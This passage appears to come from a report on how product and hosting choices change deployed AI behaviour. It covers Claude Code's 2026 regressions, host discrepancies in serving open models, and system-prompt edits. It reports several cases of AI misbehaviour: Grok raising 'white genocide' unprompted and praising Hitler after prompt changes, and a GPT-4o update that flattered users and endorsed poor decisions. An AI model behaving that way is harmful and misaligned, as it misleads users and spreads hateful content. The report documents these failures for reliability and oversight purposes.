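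A fault can also come from the product around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the company's coding tool and related products. One was the lower default effort, which the company reversed after about a month. Another was a feature meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. From March 26 to April 10, a bug caused it to delete old reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The third was a new line in the system prompt.

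The problems didn't affect developers who called the same models directly through the API. Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and the company found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. The model names didn't change, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. Benchmark scores from those first three days were measured on a version of the service that no longer exists.

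### The same open model from different hosts

Many companies can serve the same open model, and each chooses its own hardware, software and number format. A host may compress the weights to save money, use the wrong chat template or ignore a setting.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested whether hosts served four Llama models faithfully. They used a statistical test to compare each host's replies with replies generated from Meta's published weights. The replies differed significantly on 11 of 31 endpoints. Random sampling doesn't explain this, because the test compared how often different texts appeared, not whether individual replies matched.

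Some hosts also performed worse, which matters to customers in a way that a statistical difference alone may not. In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a school mathematics contest through many hosts. Several scored 93%, while Microsoft's Azure scored 80%. A Microsoft employee said Azure had been using older software that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort.

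Moonshot, which makes Kimi K2, published a program called K2 Vendor Verifier in 2025 after noticing differences between hosts. It sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to other hosts, then checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases and whether its calls fit the required schema. Some hosts returned many invalid calls. Moonshot advised them to update their serving software and use constrained decoding.

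Hosts also change their service at different rates. Chauvin and colleagues recorded 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks, 0.9 at Nebius and none at Hyperbolic, though they monitored Hyperbolic's endpoints for a combined total of only 1.8 years. An operator who uses a router such as OpenRouter should therefore fix the host as well as the model. Otherwise, two identical requests may go to companies that run the model differently.

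Closed models can also behave differently across platforms. The fallback option in UK AISI's software works only on Anthropic's own API and has no effect on Amazon Bedrock, so a flagged request could get an answer from Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's API and a refusal on Bedrock.

### When the provider edits the system prompt

In a chat app, the provider writes the system prompt, and an edit can change the replies to every user at once. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its maker, xAI, said someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation. The company then published its system prompts so outsiders could see later edits.

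In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model that added old instructions to the prompt and was active for about 16 hours. One instruction told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said that it found the harmful lines by experiment and that the underlying model was not the cause. Chauvin and colleagues count a third such incident at Grok in 2025, which xAI also blamed on an employee.

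Within a few days in April 2025, ChatGPT users received three different combinations of model and system prompt, all under the name GPT-4o. On April 25, OpenAI released an update whose training had made the model more likely to flatter users and endorse poor decisions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the system prompt to tell the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". This change was quick because it required no new weights, but it only partly fixed the problem. The next day, OpenAI began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

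Ordinary edits to a system prompt can also have unexpected effects. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the line on April 20 and now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every edit to that prompt.
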